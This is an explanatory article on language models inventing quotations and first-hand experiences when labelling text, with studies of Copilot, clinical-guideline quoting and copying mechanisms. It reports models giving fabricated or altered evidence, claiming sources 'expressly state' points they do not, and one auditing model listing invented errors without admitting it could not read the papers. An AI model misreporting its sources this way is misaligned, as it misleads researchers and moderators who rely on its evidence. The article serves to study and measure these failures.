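# Invented quotations and first-hand experiences when language models classify text

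## What does it mean for a model to invent a quotation or an experience?

Text classification means assigning each text in a collection to a category, such as "riot" for a news story or "contains personal experience" for a forum post. People used to do this by hand or train a special-purpose program on hand-sorted examples. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by describing the categories to them in ordinary words. The models often return the right category, but they sometimes attribute a personal experience to a writer whose post describes none, and sometimes support an answer with a quotation that appears nowhere in the text.

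### How a model classifies a text

In deductive coding, social scientists fix the categories in advance, then read each document themselves and assign categories to it. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for having a model do most of that reading. The model's instructions come from a codebook, which contains the definitions, rules and examples for a set of labels. A label is the category that the model assigns to a text, and its definition states what the label covers and excludes.

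Different projects can define the same label differently. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records demonstrations in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model that uses the everyday meaning of "protest" can match at most one of these definitions. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) notes that a correct label may reflect the definition, prior associations with the label's name, or patterns in the examples, so the label alone doesn't show which of these the model relied on.

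The prompt is everything that goes into the model before it answers. Halterman and Keith's prompt for a dataset on political violence in Pakistan first tells the model that it is an expert political scientist. It then lists twelve labels with their definitions, clarifications and examples, gives the news story, and ends with a reminder to write only the label. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave similarly structured prompts to 13 models and the same codebooks to three human coders, for yes-or-no tasks from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other. This agreement on labels doesn't show whether the reasons a model gives for them are any good.

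Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Pakistan codebook is 1,614 words long, or 2,083 tokens for the model Llama 3. A model writes its answer one token at a time, picking a likely continuation of the prompt and what it has written so far. Cossio (2025) notes in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that factual accuracy is not the direct goal of this process. A separate program then extracts the label. Halterman and Keith's program took the first tokens that matched a valid label. In their sample output, the model Mistral-7B wrote the label and then, despite the reminder, an explanation and a note. The note quotes "scuffles and firing" as a sign that both the crowd and the security forces had started the violence. Those words are in the news story, but they do not show who started the violence.

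Many prompts ask for an evidence field, the part of the answer where the model must give the words that justify its label. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, had models answer in a machine-readable format with one field for the label and another for the parts of the document that support it. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, used a field called "raw_quote" for each concern a parent raised in an interview about a child's special-education plan.

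The model generates the evidence field token by token, like the rest of its output. No step looks up a passage and copies it unless a designer adds one, so quotation marks don't guarantee that the quoted words appear in the source text. The field also isn't a record of how the model arrived at its label. Chew and colleagues cautioned that nobody understood well how far a model's stated reasons reflect the way it makes coding decisions.

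### One post, four errors

A small constructed example makes the possible errors easier to tell apart. The post reads:

> The new bus line is often late. Riders have complained to the council, and one driver said "the timetable is impossible".

The label "contains personal experience" means that the author recounts a first-hand experience, which is an event they lived through. The model answers yes and gives "I waited forty minutes in the rain" as evidence.

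The right answer is no, because the author makes a general complaint and reports what riders did and what a driver said. The author may take the bus every day, but the post does not recount a single journey. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) separates labelling errors caused by an incomplete definition from those caused by applying a definition incorrectly. The definition here is clear enough for this post, so the error comes from applying it incorrectly.

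The model's answer contains two errors that are easy to mistake for one. The first is an invented experience, because the answer attributes a first-hand experience to a post that reports none. The second is an invented quotation, because the answer presents words as copied from the post when they do not occur there. Two other errors can occur in the same field. An altered quotation changes the wording of a recognisable passage in the text, and an exact quotation can fail to support the label.

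Each can occur without the others. For example, suppose the post ended with one more sentence: "Last Tuesday I missed my train because of it." The correct answer would then be yes.

| Version of the post | Model's answer | Evidence given | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes (wrong) | "I waited forty minutes in the rain" | Invented experience and invented quotation |
| Original | Yes (wrong) | None; the prompt asks only for a label | Invented experience |
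| Longer | Yes (correct) | "I waited forty minutes in the rain" | Invented quotation |
| Longer | Yes (correct) | "Last week I missed my train because of it" | Altered quotation |
| Longer | Yes (correct) | "the timetable is impossible" | Real quotation that does not support the label |

If only the labels were scored, the model would get full marks on all three answers about the longer post. But a correct label doesn't guarantee that the evidence given with it is sound. In Elbakian and Carton's results on a set of health questions, GPT-4 labelled 199 documents correctly, but its evidence for them scored only 0.37 on F1, a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the passages that human annotators had marked. GPT-4 is now an old model, and low overlap is not always a mistake, since a document may contain several passages that would each support the label.

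A model can invent an experience without using quotation marks, and it can do the equivalent in other fields. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) examined how models judge whether a cited page of legal authority supports a statement. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where a model failed to catch a bad citation, it claimed in its rationale that the page "expressly states" or "directly supports" the point, or used similar wording. The model had been given the page and misreported its contents.

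It takes some judgement to decide whether a quotation has been altered or invented. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) checked quotations from Microsoft's Copilot against the datasets it had analysed. They called a quotation modified if some words had changed but the message had not, and fabricated if searches for the whole quotation, for runs of three words and for key words found nothing similar. One source passage said a New Zealand study had shown that traffic-light labels were the best way to communicate the nutritional content of processed foods. Copilot's version left out the study and stated its conclusion as fact. Jowsey and colleagues counted this as modified, though a stricter reader might object that the message had changed. They found no original for another quotation, which called workforce immigration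 "an existential issue, especially for Scotland". *Evaluating Microsoft Copilot in Qualitative Health Research* describes a milder case, in which Copilot rephrased some of the interview passages it extracted, which the method did not allow.

How often this happens varies widely, from none of 21 sampled quotations in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) to more than half in Jowsey and colleagues' test.

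Even a one-word alteration can do harm by adding a first-hand experience that the original post lacked. If a model quotes "Riders have complained to the council" from the bus-line post as "I have complained to the council", the quotation still has a recognisable source, so it counts as altered. But it would not fit Jowsey and colleagues' "modified" class, because its message is new.

A real quotation that fails to support its label is harder to spot than an invented one, because a search for the words finds them in the text. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) found that two of the excerpts one model had picked from interviews contained only the interviewer's speech. Such excerpts can be genuine and still reveal nothing about what the participant went through. The driver's remark in the bus-line post has the same defect, because someone other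 than the post's writer said it.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately measured whether models copied quotations exactly and whether those quotations supported their claims. Fourteen models answered clinical questions and had to give an exact quotation from medical guidelines for every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the other claims were partly supported. In one answer, the model advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation covered only the aspirin and the dose, not the week. Zhang and colleagues also note that a claim may be clinically correct even if its quotation does not establish it.

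### Departures from a text and false claims about the world

Researchers commonly use "hallucination" to mean plausible output that is false or has no basis. Cossio's taxonomy separates errors of factuality, which contradict real-world facts, from errors of faithfulness, which depart from the text or instructions the model received. "Thomas Edison invented the internet" is an error of factuality. If an article reports that US regulators approved a vaccine and the model writes in its summary that they rejected it, the summary is unfaithful, and a reader can tell from the article alone.

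Invented experiences, invented quotations and altered quotations are all errors of faithfulness. A real quotation that does not support its label is harder to classify this way, because the quotation itself is faithful and the error is only in the inference from it to the label.

An answer can be unfaithful to its source even if the event it describes happened. The person who wrote the bus-line post may well have waited forty minutes in the rain one day, but the post neither supports nor refutes this. In Cossio's terms, that makes the content of the sentence an extrinsic hallucination; an intrinsic one would contradict the source. The model also presented the sentence as a quotation, which is false because the words are not in the post.

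Some evidence suggests that a model's ability to stay within a document is separate from its ability to recognise the limits of its own knowledge. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, asked 14 models about people and places that do not exist, and about documents in which they had blacked out the only passage containing the answer. Scores on the two kinds of question had no detectable correlation (−0.14). Nova Pro, for example, ranked tenth on the made-up entities and first on the documents. With so few models the uncertainty is wide (−0.55 to 0.31), so the result does not prove that the abilities are independent. But it is a reason not to infer from a model's general truthfulness that it will report a supplied text correctly.

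Misremembered quotations are a separate problem. When a user asks for a line from a novel without supplying the text, the model can draw only on what it retained from training. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured this kind of recitation. For one passage of *Orlando*, Llama 2 70B had a probability below 0.001 of producing the exact words and about 0.41 of producing them with a few small changes in punctuation. In classification, the exact words are in the prompt, so faulty memory can't explain a wrong quotation. A chatbot that tells a user about its own childhood or commute is also a separate case, because it is making a claim about itself, whereas an invented experience in classification is a claim about the author of a text.

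### Who relies on the evidence

Invented quotations most directly affect researchers who code interviews or posts, because many of them ask for quotations in order to check the model. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 mark interview transcripts for three topics and store the supporting passages. The model counted 40 or 41 mentions of consent procedures where the original codebook recorded 28. A researcher can use the stored passages to decide which of the extra mentions are legitimate, provided the passages are real.

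*Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) likewise required supporting quotations from the transcript as a check on the model's output. An invented quotation is especially harmful in this kind of work because it attributes words to someone who never said them and whom the researchers invited to give their own account.

Content moderators face a similar problem. Elbakian and Carton constructed a case in which a model wrongly removes a comment that uses a swear word to praise a barbecue. A moderator has little reason to doubt an explanation that the comment contains "a personal attack", but would easily see the mistake if the explanation quoted the whole sentence. An invented quotation would hide the mistake, because the moderator would see an insult that the user never wrote.

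Other readers may not check at all. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often took citations as credible proof, so merely including a citation could make a claim seem verified when it wasn't.

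## How often do models invent quotations from a text they have been given?

Researchers working with the same set of interviews have found both a very high rate of invented quotations and none. They tested different models, gave them different amounts of text and different instructions, and didn't all count the same errors. Strong recent models copy nearly every quotation correctly when they are given the passage and told to copy word for word. Even then, the quotation often supports only part of what the model claims.

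### Microsoft Copilot on five published datasets

Jowsey and colleagues found the highest rate when they tested Copilot on thematic analysis, in which researchers group recurring ideas from interviews or documents into themes and illustrate each theme with quotations. To compare Copilot's output with human work on the same material, they looked for health studies from before 2022 whose researchers had published both their analysis and their data. Five studies qualified, including ones on an adolescent health programme in India, health policy after Brexit, and the experiences of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder.

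In September 2024 the team uploaded each dataset to Copilot with a single prompt asking for a complete thematic analysis within 800 words, with four to eight themes and quotations from participants for each theme. They did not tell Copilot to copy the quotations word for word. They ran the prompt three times per dataset but assessed only the first output.

The percentages below are averages over the five datasets. The counts follow from the average number of quotations per dataset, multiplied by five.

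| Quotations | Copilot, average share | Copilot, count | Published articles, average share | Published articles, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36.0% | 22 | 79.1% | 101 |
| Modified | 6.5% | 3 | 6.2% | 11 |
| Fabricated | 57.5% | 33 | 14.8% | 15 |

The 58% in the abstract is the 57.5% in the last row, rounded, and covers only fabricated quotations. Including modified quotations would raise it to 64.0%. The figure averages the percentages for five datasets, so a dataset with eight quotations counts as much as one with fourteen, but pooling all the quotations gives nearly the same result (33 of 58, or 57%).

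The body of the article is less reliable on this point. Jowsey and colleagues write that over half of Copilot's quotations were modified or fabricated, which is correct but vague, and then give rates of 9.3% for modified and 44.5% for fabricated quotations. In their table, those two numbers are standard deviations, which measure how much the datasets vary around the average. The human rates in the same passage, 11.2% and 20.5%, are also standard deviations.

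The standard deviation is 44.5 percentage points, so the average describes almost none of the datasets. Copilot gave 14 quotations for the interviews about ageing employees in health care, and all were correct. It gave eight for the interviews about parents with borderline traits, of which seven were fabricated and one was modified. For the other three datasets, 26 of the 36 quotations were fabricated. The errors cluster by output, so the test amounts to five trials of Copilot rather than 58, which is too few to establish a general rate.

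"Fabricated" also covers quotations with some basis in the source text. The team suspected that Copilot had merged several real statements into some of these quotations, and a loose paraphrase that shared few words with its source would also count as fabricated.

The human error rate is probably too high. The researchers who studied ageing employees interviewed 54 people but released only 15 transcripts. Jowsey and colleagues couldn't check quotations from the other 39 people, so they counted them as potentially fabricated, while saying that they were quite possibly genuine. Missing transcripts don't explain every case, because some quotations in the Indian study were untraceable even though its full dataset had been released. Jowsey and colleagues did trace another quotation from that study, but the published version has a health worker recommending "cleaning used masks", which is not in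 the transcript. In the article on parents with borderline traits, 57 quotations were exact, three were modified and none were fabricated.

In *Correction*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (November 2025) replaced two supplementary tables and a supplementary figure, including the list of all the quotations they had checked. They announced no changes to the article's main text or the tables in it, so the 57.5% figure and the misprinted rates are unchanged.

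### What 21 genuine quotations can show

In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (December 2025), Stefano De Paoli argued that Copilot had failed because of how the team had used it, and re-analysed the interviews about parents with borderline traits using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model received one interview at a time and had only to propose codes, which are short descriptive names for ideas in the text, with a quotation for each. De Paoli later used separate prompts to group the codes into themes. The model produced 273 quotations, of which De Paoli checked 21 and traced all 21 to the interviews.

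Four of the 21 quotations were missing words. De Paoli gives a similar example, in which a practitioner complains that a therapy programme never has "any childcare or school holidays or whatever", breaks off, and ends with "we need to be able to provide". The model joined the two parts into one sentence without marking the gap. De Paoli compares this to the way researchers tighten quotations for publication, and the human authors had also trimmed this passage. In the terms used here, the sample contained 17 exact quotations, four altered ones and no invented ones.

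With a sample of only 21 quotations, the true rate of invention could be well above zero even though none of those checked was invented. If the model invents a share *p* of its quotations and each one checked is an independent draw, the chance of finding no invented quotation is (1 − *p*)²¹. That chance is 34% at a true rate of 5%, 11% at a rate of 10%, and 5% at a rate of 13.3%. At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to about 13%, or up to roughly 35 invented quotations among the 273.

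By the same formula, a researcher would have to check about 300 quotations and find them all genuine to bring the upper limit down to 1%. In practice the limit is higher than the formula suggests, because several quotations may come from the same interview and errors can cluster, as they did with Copilot. De Paoli also doesn't explain how the 21 were selected. The rate of alterations is just as uncertain, since four in 21 is compatible, under the same assumption, with a true rate from 5% to 42%.

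The sample is small, but it rules out a rate like Copilot's for this set-up. If the model invented 57.5% of its quotations, a sample of 21 would contain only genuine ones about once in 60 million samples.

It is less clear why the quotations improved. De Paoli changed the model, the amount of text per prompt and the number of tasks per prompt all at once, more than a year after the Copilot test. Any one of these changes might have removed most of the errors. The reply shows that a researcher can get far better quotations from the same interviews, so the Copilot result is not a fixed property of language models, but the reply covers only one of the five datasets.

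### Phantom posts and summaries in place of excerpts

Invented quotations were rare in one earlier test, even though it used older models. In *Large Language Models Can Enable Inductive Thematic Analysis*, Deiner, Honcharov and colleagues (2024) put 768 tweets about vaccination and public figures into a single prompt. They asked three models for five themes, each with example posts, and ran each model twice. They checked the 60 example posts in the answers against the original tweets.

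| Model | Identical | Nearly identical | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Instant | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 2 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

A "phantom" post was one that resembled nothing in the prompt, while "nearly identical" covered slips such as a missing full stop or an added number. The phantom rate is 2 of 60 examples (3.3%), not 2 of 768 tweets, and with so few examples the true rate could be as high as 12%. Tweets may also be easier to quote than interviews, because a model can reproduce a short tweet whole, while quoting an interview requires choosing where the quotation starts and stops.

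A genuine quotation could still be poor evidence. In its first run, GPT-4 copied all ten examples exactly. One of its themes was concern about the effect of anti-vaccine celebrities on public health, but one of the posts it gave for that theme expressed no concern about public health. In that post, a fan remarked on having to support a different tennis player from now on.

A different error appears in *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*. The researchers had GPT-4o pick excerpts from 20 interviews with healthcare workers who had taken part in a virtual-reality simulation of stressful work. They gave the same prompts to the ordinary model and to a version that could also consult a standard guide to thematic analysis, which they had supplied as a knowledge base.

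The version with the guide returned 251 excerpts, and 68 of them (27%) were interpretive summaries rather than the participants' words. The ordinary version returned 417 excerpts, and its recorded errors were less serious. Eleven excerpts contained only the interviewer's speech, two were irrelevant, three replaced hesitations with ellipses, and five omitted filler words without marking the omission. The prompts were identical, so the guide is the most likely cause of the summaries, but the researchers report only one comparison and did not test this.

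These 68 summaries do not fit clearly into either class of wrong quotation. Like an altered quotation, each presumably has a source in the interview, but the model wrote it in its own words.

The choice of what to count can change a rate tenfold. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (2026) tests three models and reports three error rates for the same coding. In 1.2% of the segments, the text did not support the code the model assigned. Including segments in which the researcher was speaking raises the rate to 8.6%, and also including segments that only partly matched the code raises it to 12.4%. None of these is a rate of invented quotations, although the paper calls the first a "strict hallucination rate".

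### Fourteen models on clinical guidelines

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test, with more than 10,000 quotations in its main round. They built a question-answering system on four American guidelines, covering high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. For each of 74 subsections, GPT-4o mini wrote one question asking for a fact, one about a particular patient, and one about how to discuss the options with a patient, making 222 questions in total.

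Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, selected the relevant guideline sections for each question once, and all fourteen models then worked from the same sections. Zhang and colleagues told them to answer in two or three short sentences and to attach to every claim a short passage copied word for word. They scored the answers in steps:

1. They identified the sentences that made a clinical claim and checked whether each had a quotation attached.
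2. A program searched for each quotation in the section the model had cited, ignoring small differences in formatting and allowing a marked ellipsis. The share that passed is the verbatim compliance rate.
3. A judge model read each claim beside its genuine quotations and decided whether they supported all of it, part of it or none of it.

In the table, the first two columns are shares of a model's quotations, and the last is a share of its claims.

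| Model | Passed the check | Matched character for character | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.7% | 98.9% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.2% | 93.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 96.7% | 78.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 97.4% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 96.9% | 36.4% |
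| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.8% | 94.6% | 59.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.6% | 90.0% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 94.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.5% | 88.5% | 60.3% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 78.8% | 61.7% | 21.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 44.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 55.8% | 13.2% |

For each of eleven of the fourteen models, at least 94.5% of quotations passed. For the other three, which are small, cheap models, between a fifth and a third failed. These failures include altered quotations as well as invented ones, which Zhang and colleagues did not separate, and a genuine passage would also fail if the model attributed it to the wrong section. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore invented at most 31% of its quotations, the share that failed.

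All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the check. The model made 658 claims, 13 of them without a quotation. The quotations fully supported 244 claims (37.1%), partly supported 399, and did not support two.

In most of the partly supported claims, the model had added a detail that the quotation did not contain. GLM-5.2 made this kind of error when it gave doses for two statins and the reduction in cholesterol to expect from them. Its quotation gave the names of the drugs and the patients they suit, but not the doses or the size of the reduction. Less often, a model stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did, or applied it to more patients.

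Long sentences are part of the explanation, because a claim with more details needs more evidence. More than half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims ran to 35 words or more, and the quotations fully supported only 28.1% of these, compared with 59.3% of its claims under 25 words. But for GPT-5.4, the figures were 72.1% for the longer claims and 81.0% for the shorter ones, so sentence length can't explain the whole gap between the two models.

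Most of the details missing from the quoted evidence were in the guideline rather than invented. Zhang and colleagues had a judge model search the guideline sections for passages that would complete the evidence, and it found them for 316 of Claude Opus 5's claims. Counting those claims as supported raises the supported share from 37.1% to 85.1%. Claude Opus 5 had usually drawn on the guideline for the whole claim but quoted too little of it. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell such a claim from one with an invented detail.

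Changing the instruction closed part of the gap. When the team asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim, instead of a "short" passage, Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0%, but its copying hardly changed.

The 37.1% is also somewhat low by chance, since two repeat runs with the original prompt gave 43.4% and 43.2%. The results also depend on the judge. Of the claims that had a genuine quotation, the main judge rated 37.8% as fully supported, while Grok 4.3, a stricter judge, rated 29.6% that way. Two human annotators each agreed with the main judge on about nine in ten of the 70 cases they labelled. These differences are too small to close the gap between copying and support.

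The conditions favoured the models. The team wrote every question from a passage in the guidelines, so there was almost always something relevant to quote. When a model labels forum posts, many will contain nothing to quote for a given label, and this test doesn't show what the model does then. Guidelines are also edited prose, without the false starts and filler words that models tend to remove when quoting interviews.

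### Why the rates differ so much

The instruction to copy word for word seems to matter even for strong models. Chen and Ou asked models to give parents' concerns from ten interview transcripts in the parent's own words, but did not say that the quotations must be verbatim. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations appeared exactly in the transcript, compared with the 97.4% that passed in the clinical test, where the instruction was explicit. Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.6% on the interviews.

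The missing instruction probably isn't the only reason for that difference. The transcripts were in Traditional Chinese, and the check was strict about punctuation. When Chen and Ou ignored punctuation, both models' rates rose to 59.4%. With the same instruction, DeepSeek V3.2 reached 95.0% and Llama 4 Maverick 94.4%, so some models copy by default while others paraphrase. Extra training on examples of the task can also teach a model to copy, and it raised one model's rate from 25.0% to 81.0%.

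Researchers have run into the same problem in ordinary use. *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials* (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 to extract "key quotes or phrases" from what cancer patients had said. In a trial on 20 online comments, this wording let the models return paraphrased summaries, which made the quotations hard to verify. Before analysing the remaining comments, the researchers rewrote the prompt to require verbatim quotations.

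More demanding instructions can make a weak model perform worse. When Zhang and colleagues asked for passages that supported every point, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with at least one genuine quotation fell from 36.3% to 21.1%.

The product a model is built into also matters, because it can control how much of an uploaded document the model receives. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about up to 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They found at least one unsupported statement in 40% of the answers from ChatGPT and from Gemini, but in 13% of those from NotebookLM, which retrieves passages and cites them. Several of the errors were fabricated quotations, which the team did not count separately. More often, a tool presented one person's opinion as fact. There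 were 40 answers in total and one person marked them, so the gap between the tools may be partly chance, and the team describe their numbers as a rough guide.

The evidence on text length is mixed. Jowsey and colleagues found that Copilot took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages, although some datasets ran to more than 150 pages. That fits De Paoli's view that they had given Copilot too much text at once. But the 768 tweets also went into a single prompt, and the models invented very few posts. Hagar and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini made errors on the most specific TikTok question whether they were given ten documents or many more. None of these teams varied length alone while counting invented quotations, so the effect of length is unknown.

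The results don't improve steadily over time, since GPT-4 copied tweets more accurately than Copilot later copied interviews. The clinical test is better evidence because it gave all its models the same questions and sections. Among OpenAI's small models, 66.2% of GPT-4.1 mini's quotations passed, compared with 99.1% and 94.5% for the newer GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. The two newer models also reasoned before answering, which GPT-4.1 mini cannot do, so reasoning may explain the gain as much as better training does.

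The share of claims that are fully supported has not risen in the same way. Among the eleven models that copied well, it ranges from 33.1% to 78.3%, and GPT-5 mini did better than the newer GPT-5.4 mini. If these results carry over from clinical questions to labelling, which none of these studies tested, a strong model that labels a post "contains personal experience" will usually quote words that appear in the post. The more likely error is that those words describe someone else's experience, or no experience at all.

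## Why does a model write a quotation that the text does not contain?

A model predicts a quotation word by word, so at any step it may write another word that fits instead of the next word of the source. Researchers have tested this directly by asking models to copy passages from documents in the prompt. They have also tested what models do when the answer format requires a quotation that doesn't exist. Researchers have inferred the other proposed causes from related tasks: one wrong word may lead to more, a model that writes the label first may then write evidence to match it, and training may favour giving an answer over leaving a blank.

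### Copying one token at a time

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software picks one of the high scorers. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured these scores while small open models reproduced passages from contracts, scientific articles and program code. For each token they computed a "source margin":

source margin = score of the next token in the source − highest score of any other token

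A model that always takes the top-scoring token keeps copying if the margin is above zero and writes something else if it is below zero.

In the model Qwen3-8B, most correctly copied tokens had a wide margin, and errors clustered where the margin was close to zero. In the middle of a passage, a plausible wrong token sometimes scored slightly higher than the right one. At the end of a passage, the next token in the source sometimes scored slightly higher than the token that should have followed the quotation, so the model copied too much. A model could also stop too soon. One model, asked for the full description of a laboratory procedure, stopped after the first sentence because the margin fell below zero at the first word of the second.

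Many systems draw each token at random, weighted by score, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. At a common setting, with only two candidates, the chance of drawing the wrong one is 1/(1 + e^margin), where the margin is the right token's score minus the wrong one's. A margin of 5 gives 0.7%, and a margin of 0.5 gives 38%. Small risks also add up over a long quotation. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 40-token quotation would be exact only 67% of the time.

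Zhang, Gao and colleagues built an add-on whose results are further evidence that near-ties cause errors. It proposes a stretch of source text and applies a small trained correction to each token's margin. Averaged over three models and four tasks, the add-on raised the share of exact copies from 51.9% to 70.3%. Without the correction, it changed each model's share by at most about half a percentage point.

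Some failures had causes other than miscopying. When the models had to find requested clauses in contracts and put them into a structured answer, they produced an exact match in only 6% to 19% of cases. Extra training on the task raised this to between 90% and 99%, which suggests the models could copy well enough but had often misjudged what to quote or how to format it. The much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro reached only 56%, so size alone didn't solve the problem.

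In the bus-line post, a single wrong choice between two almost equally likely words could lead to a wrong quotation. Suppose the model has written "Riders have complained to the". The post continues with "council", but "company" is also plausible. If the model picks "company", which isn't in the post, it has no matching passage to follow and may continue with whatever fits. The start of a quotation may be even riskier, because the model hasn't yet copied any words that identify a place in the post. If it starts with "I", which the post never uses, a natural continuation is "waited forty minutes in the rain".

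A model that departs from the text once may therefore be more likely to do so again, but this is an inference. Zhang, Gao and colleagues did not measure it, and it did not happen in one of their examples, where a model copying a random string of characters wrote a lower-case "p" for a capital "P" and then continued correctly.

### Heads that copy words and heads that copy meaning

Interpretability researchers have traced copying to attention heads, small components of a model that draw information from earlier tokens at each step. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest kind that copies, the induction head. If the current token appeared earlier in the prompt, the head finds the token that followed it there and raises that token's score. If the prompt contains "complained to", for example, the head raises the score of "to" after a later "complained". *Retrieval Heads are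 Dynamic* (2026) describes a small set of heads that do similar work over long documents.

A model that copies by matching nearby words can lose its place when the wording repeats. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens until it filled 1,000, then changed some of the tokens at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained. By contrast, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites an experiment in which frontier models copied random strings almost flawlessly, although Qwen3.5 once turned a string of 300 identical characters into one of 79,984. In an interview, a model might slip from one passage into another at a recurring phrase such as "I think that", but these experiments used artificial strings and did not test this possibility.

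Altered quotations may have a different cause. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some attention heads copy exact tokens while others copy the meaning of a whole word or name. When they disabled the most influential meaning-copying heads by replacing their output with an average, Llama 2 7B got worse at translation and synonyms but still copied words exactly. It could still translate, but no longer copy nonsense, when they disabled the most influential token-copying heads in the same way.

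The team then disabled 32 token-copying heads and asked for an exact copy of a literary sentence. The model paraphrased it, dropping "not without pleasure" and changing "in many cases" to "many times". With the same number of heads disabled, Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop more compactly.

These outputs resemble the altered quotations that researchers find in ordinary use. *VetScore* (2026) also provides evidence of paraphrasing. Six models answered veterinary questions with excerpts from sources, and most of the excerpts that failed an exact match differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases, according to the model that classified them. But Feucht and colleagues disabled the heads deliberately, and they did not show that the same heads fail when an intact model misquotes an interview.

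*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) notes that copying involves selecting a source as well as transferring its content. If a text quotes a bus driver and the model presents the driver's remark as the writer's own experience, it has copied the words exactly but from the wrong source.

### When the text competes with what the model expects

During training, a model memorises facts and learns how texts usually go. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models with prompts that contradicted memorised facts. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, but the rate also depended heavily on the wording of the question, which changed it by 95 percentage points for Qwen3-14B. Replacing the bare false claim with a coherent passage of about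 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the prompt.

No fixed set of attention heads seems to determine whether a model's output follows the prompt or its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that a small change in how strongly the prompt and memory disagreed could switch heads from promoting the prompt's answer to promoting the remembered one, or the reverse.

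In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) pushed small models towards either copying from the prompt or recalling a stored fact by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity. Copying took a push of 3 on their scale, while recall took 30. They conclude that copying is easier to induce, but the weaker push also succeeded less often. On one set of questions, it made Gemma 2 2B copy in 34% of cases, whereas the stronger push restored the stored fact in 66%.

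These experiments used short factual answers, so they apply to quotations only by analogy. When a model reads a post it has never seen, the text competes with the model's general expectation of what such posts contain, not with a stored version of the post. This is harder to test because a general expectation has no single answer to look for.

An error-finding experiment suggests that when a model lacks the text, it may invent quotations that fit what it expects to find. For *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers, including absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir", and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. Given 48 papers in batches of eight, the model found 4 of the 144 planted errors. Its output also listed absurdities that appeared in none of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel", with page numbers and the supposed original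 text, and never indicated that it had been unable to process a batch.

However, the model had received links to the papers and may have been unable to open them. The result is a good example of a model making up missing content in the expected style, but weak evidence about how models quote a text that is in the prompt.

### When the label comes first

Many prompts ask for the label and then the evidence. Everything the model has already written becomes part of the input for its next token, so the order determines what depends on what:

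- **Label first:** P(label | text) × P(evidence | text, label)
- **Evidence first:** P(evidence | text) × P(label | text, evidence)

Here P(A | B) is the probability that the model writes A, given B. If the model has already written "yes" for the bus-line post, the most likely continuation is a sentence that would justify that answer, but the post contains no such sentence.

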